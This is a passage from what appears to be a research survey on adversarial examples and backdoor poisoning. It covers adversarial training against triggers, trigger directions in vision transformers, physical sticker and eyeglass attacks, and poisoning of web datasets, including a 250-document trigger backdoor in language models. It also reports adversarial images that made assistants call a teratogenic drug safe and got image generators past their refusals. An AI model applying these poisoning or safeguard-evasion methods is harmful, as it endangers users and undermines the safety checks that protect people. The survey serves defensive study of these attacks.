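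This time the clean and poisoned examples conflict. Suppose a poisoned 7 has the "X" and the label "0". The attack on a clean 7 can add the same "X", but that picture keeps the label "7". No model can satisfy both requirements, and clean examples outnumber poisoned ones.

The training errors suggest that the network learned almost none of the false labels. Without poison, the adversarially trained network got 2% of its training pictures wrong. With 5%, 15%, 20% and 30% of the training set poisoned, it got 7%, 17%, 22% and 33% wrong. Its error rate on training pictures under attack also rose, from 9% without poison to 41% with 30% poisoned. Manoj and Blum suggest that the owner can treat an unexpectedly high error rate under attack as a sign to inspect the data. But with 5% poisoned, that rate was only 13%, and an owner might not notice that it was high without a clean dataset for comparison.

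The three studies differ in several ways that matter:

| | Weng and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Manoj and Blum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
| Trigger | Small sticker | Checkerboard, corner marks, blends and warps | Faint "X" |
| Poisoned labels | Correct | Correct or false, depending on the test | False |
| Training budget | ℓ∞ of 0.3 or 8/255 in the main tests | ℓ∞ of 4/255 to 16/255, and other kinds of change | ℓ∞ of 0.3 |
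| ASR after adversarial training | Higher | Higher or lower | Much lower |

The two MNIST experiments are the most useful to compare because both used a budget of 0.3. A white sticker on MNIST's black background changes pixels by up to 1.0, more than three times that budget, while the "X" never exceeds it. This probably explains much of the disagreement, but the labels also differed. The correct-label attack started with an ASR of 17.2%, which left plenty of room for an increase, while the false-label attack started at 100%, so its ASR could only fall. A controlled test would vary only the strength of one trigger, from below 0.3 to 1.0.

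### Poison that weakens the training itself

If an attacker has altered the training data, adversarial training at ε may fail to produce a robust model, even when all the changes stay within ε. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proves this in a simple case with one strong feature and many weak ones, much like the case Tsipras and colleagues used.

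Suppose each weak feature has a mean of 0.02 in the direction of the correct label, and an attack can shift each feature by at most 0.04. On clean data, the attack used during training can shift this mean to −0.02, so the model learns to ignore the weak features. If a poisoner first adds 0.04 to every weak feature in the direction of the correct label, the mean rises to 0.06. The training attack can then lower it only to 0.02, so the model learns to rely on the weak features. At test time the mean is back at 0.02, and an attack of 0.04 shifts it to −0.02.

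In this example, a training budget of 0.06 would be enough. Tao and colleagues prove that, for any dataset and any poison bounded by ε, training with a budget of 2ε is enough to ensure robustness at ε, provided that it minimises the worst-case loss. Each poisoned picture lies within ε of its original, so everything within ε of the original lies within 2ε of the poisoned version. In practice, Tao and colleagues recommend a budget of about 1.5ε to 1.75ε.

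This attack reduces robustness in general and plants no trigger. The theory also mostly assumes that the attacker can alter the whole training set, which is far more power than a typical backdoor attacker needs. The attack still matters for backdoors because an owner who relies on robustness at ε to block faint triggers has to be sure that training on the poisoned data achieved that robustness.

### Room for a second rule

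Manoj and Blum also offer a theory of when a backdoor is possible. They define memorisation capacity as the number of separate groups of unusual inputs that a family of models can label arbitrarily without changing its predictions on ordinary data. In their setting, with two classes and false labels, an attacker can plant a backdoor if and only if this capacity is at least one for the available triggers.

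A linear classifier of MNIST digits can contain a backdoor that relies on a pixel clean digits never use. The corner pixel is always 0 in clean digits, so its weight has no effect on their scores. Suppose a clean digit has a score of −3, where a positive score means the target class. If training gives the corner pixel a weight of 10, turning it white (from 0 to 1) raises the score to 7. Changing it by 0.031 adds only 0.31, so a small-budget attack on this pixel wouldn't reveal the backdoor. If clean digits occupied only 600 of the 784 dimensions, there would be room for at least 184 such backdoors.

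Under further assumptions, the theory also shows that removing enough poisoned examples from a dataset is nearly equivalent to learning a model that resists backdoors. One assumption is that the defender knows the set of possible triggers and can minimise the worst-case loss over it. This is realistic for changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, but much less so for arbitrary stickers, blends and warps.

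*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) uses tools from cryptography to study backdoors that a model's owner plants as a watermark, to show later that a copy is theirs. It proves that at least one of three things exists for every learning task: such a watermark, a defence against adversarial examples, or an attack that fools every model trainable with given resources.

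"At least one" allows for more than one, and Głuch and colleagues construct tasks for which both a watermark and an adversarial defence exist. So even in theory, a defence against adversarial examples does not rule out backdoors. Their definitions are stricter than those in most experiments, since both the watermark's test inputs and the third kind of attack must look like ordinary data to anyone with limited computing power, which excludes something like a bright sticker.

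A 2022 construction by Goldwasser and colleagues uses digital signatures to hide a backdoor. No observer with limited computing power can distinguish the resulting model from a clean one. The attacker trains the model, which gives them more control than poisoning some of its data would.

### Adversarial examples that land on the target class

Although test-time robustness and backdoor resistance are different properties, a backdoor can change a model's adversarial examples. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran untargeted attacks on CNNs and recorded the wrong labels that the models predicted. For a clean CIFAR-10 model, the labels were spread almost evenly over the nine wrong classes, at about 11% each. A backdoored model classified more than 40% of the adversarial examples as the backdoor's target class. Its internal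 features for these examples also resembled its features for pictures with the trigger. The attack seems to have often found the shortcut created by the poisoned data.

Niu and colleagues give a theorem for linear models that sets a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the adversarial change and the trigger. The bound never exceeds 0.38, even with an unlimited amount of poison, so the theorem doesn't guarantee their conclusion that the two are very similar. The actual similarity can be higher, and the experiments are stronger evidence for their conclusion than the theorem.

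The same link suggests a way to remove a backdoor. Niu and colleagues generate adversarial examples against the backdoored model, label them correctly, and fine-tune the model on them. Inside the model, these pictures resemble triggered ones, so it learns to stop associating the trigger's features with the target class. In adversarial training on the original poisoned data, by contrast, the triggered pictures keep the attacker's labels. An owner can also break the association by recovering the trigger and fine-tuning the model on correctly labelled triggered pictures of every class. When Weng and colleagues applied a defence of this kind to their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the sticker's ASR dropped from 99.9% to 0%.

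### One direction in a vision transformer

Karayalçin and colleagues looked for the same link inside ViTs. They took pairs of pictures, one clean and one with the trigger, and averaged the difference between their internal values at a given layer. The result is a single direction r, scaled to length 1, that represents the trigger. They then changed the weights so that no layer could add anything along that direction:

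W′ = W − r·rᵀ·W.

If r points along the first of two axes, a layer that used to add (3, 4) to the internal values now adds (0, 4).

Across 33 backdoored ViT-B/16 models, removing this direction lowered the mean ASR from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The models gave 64.7% of triggered pictures their true label, up from 2.1%. The main exception was the blended trigger on CIFAR-100, where one model's ASR fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%. Adding the direction to the internal values of clean pictures produced the target label 93.7% of the time on average. Together, these results are strong evidence that the direction helps cause the backdoor's behaviour.

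However, clean accuracy can hide some of the damage. One CIFAR-100 model with a trigger called TrojanNN went from recognising 90% of clean target-class pictures to recognising none. With 100 classes, losing one lowers overall clean accuracy by at most one percentage point. The change may have removed the target class as well as the trigger from that model. Many other models kept most of their ability to recognise the target class.

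The method is a research tool rather than a practical defence, because finding the direction requires knowing the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues also tried to detect backdoors from the weights alone. This worked well for WaNet and for BPP, an attack that reduces the number of colour levels, but not at all for attacks with localised triggers, such as TrojanNN.

They next ran PGD on clean pictures with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. In CIFAR-10 models trained with 10% poisoned data, the share of the resulting pictures classified as the target class was 38% for WaNet and 20% for BadNets, compared with 11% expected from an even spread. On CIFAR-100 the shares were about 4% and 8%, and other classes had similar shares. The drift towards the target class that Niu and colleagues reported therefore seems less dependable when there are many classes.

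Landing on the target class also doesn't prove that an attack used the backdoor. To check, the researchers compared the internal change caused by PGD with the trigger direction. The table gives the average cosine similarity in a middle layer of the same CIFAR-100 models:

| Backdoor | Pictures that landed on the target class | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 0.72 | −0.18 |
| BPP | 0.84 | 0.21 |
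| BadNets | 0.08 | 0.08 |

PGD used the backdoor's direction for the two subtle triggers but not for the visible square. On Tiny-ImageNet, it also used that direction for SSBA, which adds a different faint pattern to each picture. This fits the argument about budgets, since a change of 8/255 can imitate the internal effect of some subtle triggers but apparently can't reproduce that of a bright square. An owner who attacks a suspect model with PGD may therefore find a backdoor with a subtle trigger but miss one with a visible trigger.

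PGD could also move triggered pictures away from the target label, and this worked for every kind of trigger tested. Roughly 20% to 50% of the pictures returned to their original class, although the attack aimed only for any label other than the target. So a small change can often switch a backdoor off, even when a change of the same size wouldn't switch it on.

### Which kinds of robustness carry over

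Robustness protects against a backdoor when the trigger is a change that the finished model resists. True robustness at 8/255 blocks any trigger that changes each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, but guarantees nothing against a visible sticker. In the CIFAR-10 tests, robustness to small movements of pixels helped against a checkerboard trigger but left most of a blended trigger's effect in place.

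Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget doesn't reliably protect against small square triggers either. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched unpoisoned models for patterns that act like triggers. In ImageNet ResNet-50s adversarially trained with small ℓ2 budgets, it consistently found small squares with an attack success rate (ASR) above 70%. At a budget of 5.0, only squares too large to be realistic triggers worked. For another kind of trigger, the ASR was 20% at a budget of 1.0 but 60% at 3.0, so a larger budget did not always help.

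Certificates against adversarial patches are better suited to a square trigger. They cover any content in the square, so they also hold for a backdoored model. The model would still need high certified accuracy after training on the poisoned data, and the certificates don't cover triggers that blend a pattern into the image or warp it, because these alter the whole image.

ViTs are slightly more robust than CNNs to changes of a quarter of a pixel step, and they tolerate noise and randomly missing squares. This robustness does not extend to backdoors, because none of the tests for it includes the pattern that the attacker taught the model to recognise.

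## Evidence from deployed systems

Most laboratory attacks give the model exactly the pixel values that the attacker computed. A deployed system may instead receive the picture through a camera, run other checks before and after the model, and return no scores. These differences can make an attack harder, even though the model still has adversarial examples.

### Printed pictures, eyeglass frames and stickers

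Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples survive printing. They printed clean and altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, and classified the cropped photos with Inception v3. They had access to the model's weights but did not adapt the changes to the camera. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 16 out of 255, with 102 randomly chosen pictures per attack.

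| Attack | Altered, original file | Altered, photographed | Unaltered, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Iterative, aimed at the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The attack that was most effective on digital images was the least effective after the images were printed and photographed, because this process destroyed most of its finely tuned changes while FGSM's cruder ones survived. Tests on digital images can therefore rank attacks in the wrong order for a system that gets its input from a camera.

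Sharif and colleagues (2016) designed an attack on face-recognition networks that could be printed on the frames of a pair of glasses. They had the networks' weights and changed only the frames, which covered about 6% of the picture, but the changes there could be large. Large changes mattered because printing and scanning shifted colour values by 22.9 on average, whereas an average change of 1.7 over the whole face had been enough to fool a network digitally. They optimised the design using many photos of the wearer, favouring smooth patterns and avoiding colours that the printer couldn't reproduce. Each frame cost about $0.22 to print.

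Three of the researchers wore the glasses indoors, at a fixed distance from the camera and with a neutral expression. They avoided recognition in 80% to 100% of photos, though one of them needed larger frames to evade one network. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable. Of six attempts, two worked in every photo, two in about 88% and two in about 16%. When the system also required a minimum confidence, the two weakest attempts never worked.

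Eykholt and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the sign the attackers' chosen label in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car. But this was a research classifier whose weights the attackers had, not a car manufacturer's installed system.

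### Four commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car system in real driving, although the attackers had no access to its weights. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), by Wang, Xie and colleagues, examines whether such attacks work more generally. The team reproduced three published attacks, including one by Eykholt and colleagues, and tested them on four recent car models from leading US brands. Each attack uses stickers to stop the car from detecting a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign.

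The team computed the stickers using two public detection models as substitutes for the cars' own. They drove the cars past the signs at up to 5 mph, on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, three times for each set-up. The cars recognised every unaltered sign. Of the 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign, two hid the sign in all three runs, both with the stop sign and the same car. The other 28 never hid it. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on models the attacker couldn't see.

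Wang and colleagues think one major reason may be the cars' memory. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second, and still responded to it when they passed its position a minute after the team had hidden it. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the stickers have an independent 90% chance of working at each, the sign stays hidden throughout only about 35% of the time. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a fake sign, because one false detection is enough.

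Memory can't explain all the failed attacks, however. The one car without it resisted all six set-ups tried on it, and the car that the stickers fooled had it. In some cases the stickers probably didn't transfer to the car's sign-recognition model. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous, because it counts all the sales of five brands, and they tested only one car model from each of four.

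### What practitioners report

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations, most of which lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning systems, detect attacks on them or respond. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. About 17% said yes, but only five described an attack on the machine learning itself. Many of the other descriptions were vague or concerned ordinary security problems such as data breaches and botnets.

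Three of the five cases were evasion. In one, users spammed a recruitment system to improve their job search. The other two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The remaining two cases were poisoning. In one, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. The respondents were volunteers, many from online communities, so five in 139 is not a good estimate of how common attacks are.

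*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 practitioners about what outsiders can access. Only 4.1% reported that a third party could both see the model and submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% reported the access needed for black-box evasion. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries and about as many allowed unlimited queries, but only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range most query attacks in the comparison need. Few outsiders could therefore run a white-box attack on these systems, though white-box tests are still the right way to measure a model's weakness.

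### Attackers who don't need gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers mostly use simpler methods than computing gradients. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. A security company then gave them data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, so human experts had to check them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that attackers have known for decades.

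In a 2021 contest, teams tried to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries therefore misses much of the effort behind an attack, since working out how to save queries takes time.

A deployed model is also only one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detector, for example, has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The top layers block bulk attacks, including those that rely on repeated queries, and few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system's response isn't immediate, so a spammer may not learn which message triggered it. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds query attacks less effective against cloud services than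 research papers suggested, and attributes the difference to common mistakes in how those papers measured efficiency.

The paper's title goes further than its evidence, as Apruzzese and colleagues recognise. On whether real attackers compute gradients, they write, "We cannot prove it (yet)". The absence of reports is weak evidence because a successful evasion leaves a page marked harmless, which nobody may ever check. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would also have missed the confident mistakes that gradient attacks often produce.

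*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) argues the opposite, that real attackers are turning to adversarial techniques. Part of its evidence is the same set of 9,000 pages. It says these pages evaded the detector, but Apruzzese and colleagues say only that the detector was uncertain about them. It also counts tricks based on domain expertise as adversarial, so the disagreement is partly about what "adversarial" means. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection.

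### Adversarial images against AI assistants

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026) provides the strongest evidence that small changes to images can matter in deployed products. The attack targets assistants that people ask to check a photograph or recommend a product. The attacker alters an image so that the assistant perceives something different from what people see. For example, a user might post a photo of a poisonous mushroom that the assistant mistakes for an edible one. Training the assistant to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because it is already following its rules and answering honestly about what it perceives.

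The attacker can submit a picture but doesn't know the assistant's weights or architecture. The researchers therefore computed the changes on several public CLIP models. They used PGD to move the picture's internal representation towards that of a chosen target, usually with a budget of 8/255, and relied on transfer. They tested six assistants (Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus, GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.2), along with several image generators. The main results were:

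| Attacker's aim | Altered pictures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Have a real historical photo called fake | 8, with five tries each | 37.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 100% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview) |
| Stop the model from naming the person shown | 90 | 84.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 95.6% (Grok 4.2 and Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Have it name a particular other person | 90 | 22.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 54.4% (Grok 4.2) |
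| Have a nude picture redrawn as a cartoon | 100 | 70% to 100%, depending on the generator and target |
| Have a protected public figure drawn in a new scene | 100 | 86% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview) |

GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are missing from the naming tests because they refuse to identify people. In the last two tests, the generators refused every unaltered picture.

Some cases could cause serious harm. The researchers altered a photo of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to resemble a prenatal supplement. Five of the six assistants called it safe during pregnancy in all five tries, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug. This attack needed a perturbation budget of 32/255 because the assistants read the text on the packet well.

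The researchers chose suitable pictures and targets by hand, and the changes can be visible in high-resolution images. An assistant's explanation of its answer may also reveal the attack, as when Grok praised a worn-out pair of shoes as Air Jordans. But an attacker can try many versions privately and post only one that works. The method of attacking several substitute models at once is also old, and Liu and colleagues used it in 2016.

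This result matters more now that many products rely on similar image encoders. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes ViTs and CLIP-type encoders as shared foundations whose weaknesses spread to every system built on them. An attacker who can fool public encoders may therefore fool several products with one picture. But the experiment doesn't show that ViTs are easier to fool than CNNs, because the commercial encoders are secret and there was no matched comparison. Similar training data could also explain the transfer.

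### Poisoning data from the web

Few outsiders can edit a company's training set directly. In the survey of 271 practitioners, 6.6% said their training data was publicly accessible. But among those whose data was not publicly accessible, about 17% took more than half of it from public sources, where an attacker might alter it before the company collects it. Nearly half of all respondents fine-tuned models made by others, which could already contain a backdoor.

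*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60. The dataset of about 400 million captioned pictures is distributed as a list of captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose registration has expired, so an attacker can buy these domains and put different pictures there.

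The attacker can't change the captions this way, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack. If a caption describes a truck, for example, the attacker can pair it with a picture of a cat containing the trigger to create a falsely labelled example. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Carlini and Terzis planted a backdoor in a CLIP-type model by altering only 300 of three million captioned pictures (0.01%). Dataset makers can publish a cryptographic hash of each picture so that users can reject any file that has changed, but this check also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized.

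Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues describe another attack on datasets built from copies of sites such as Wikipedia, which are made at predictable times. The attacker edits a page just before it is copied, so the edit stays in the dataset even if moderators soon undo it on the site.

For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents compromised all of them to a similar degree. In the main experiment, these documents created a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

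This is a reason to doubt that large image datasets dilute poison until it is harmless, but it doesn't establish how many poisoned images an attacker would need. A rare phrase is the same string of text every time, while an image model has to detect its trigger among varying pixels, often against a clearly visible object of another class. Yuan and colleagues tested different poisoning rates on ImageNet, but the number of poisoned images and their share of the data rise together in a single dataset, so the tests can't separate the two effects. To separate them, researchers would have to keep the number of poisoned images fixed and train on increasingly large clean datasets.

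### How NIST separates evasion from poisoning

NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists evasion and poisoning as separate classes of attack on predictive models such as image classifiers, and puts backdoors under poisoning. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier taxonomy by Tabassi and colleagues that also separates training attacks from testing attacks.

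NIST recommends different defences against evasion and poisoning. It discusses adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification for evasion, and cleaning the training data and more robust training methods for poisoning. For backdoors, it also discusses inspecting the finished model and reconstructing the trigger.

### Incidents and demonstrations

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews alleged real-world attacks, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It puts attacks by academics in a separate category, even when the target was a live product, because nobody acted maliciously and it may be unclear who would want to carry out such an attack. By this standard, the tests on commercial cars and AI assistants count as demonstrations.

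One real incident involved Microsoft's Twitter chatbot. According to Kakkad and colleagues, the bot learned from its conversations, users sent it abusive messages, and within 24 hours it was posting harmful tweets. This was poisoning in a broad sense, without a hidden trigger or optimisation. The labelling sabotage reported in the survey by Grosse and colleagues is another incident, though the only evidence for it is one anonymous answer.

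The 2026 evidence on adversarial images consists of demonstrations. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes their use by real attackers only as a future possibility. It does mention a real incident in late 2025, when users had Grok generate millions of sexual deepfakes, mostly of women. X then tightened its moderation of edits to pictures of women. The researchers tested Grok's image generator with AI-generated pictures of women, which they altered so that the model misidentified the women as men. It refused every request to remove clothing from the unaltered pictures but accepted 81% of requests for the altered ones.
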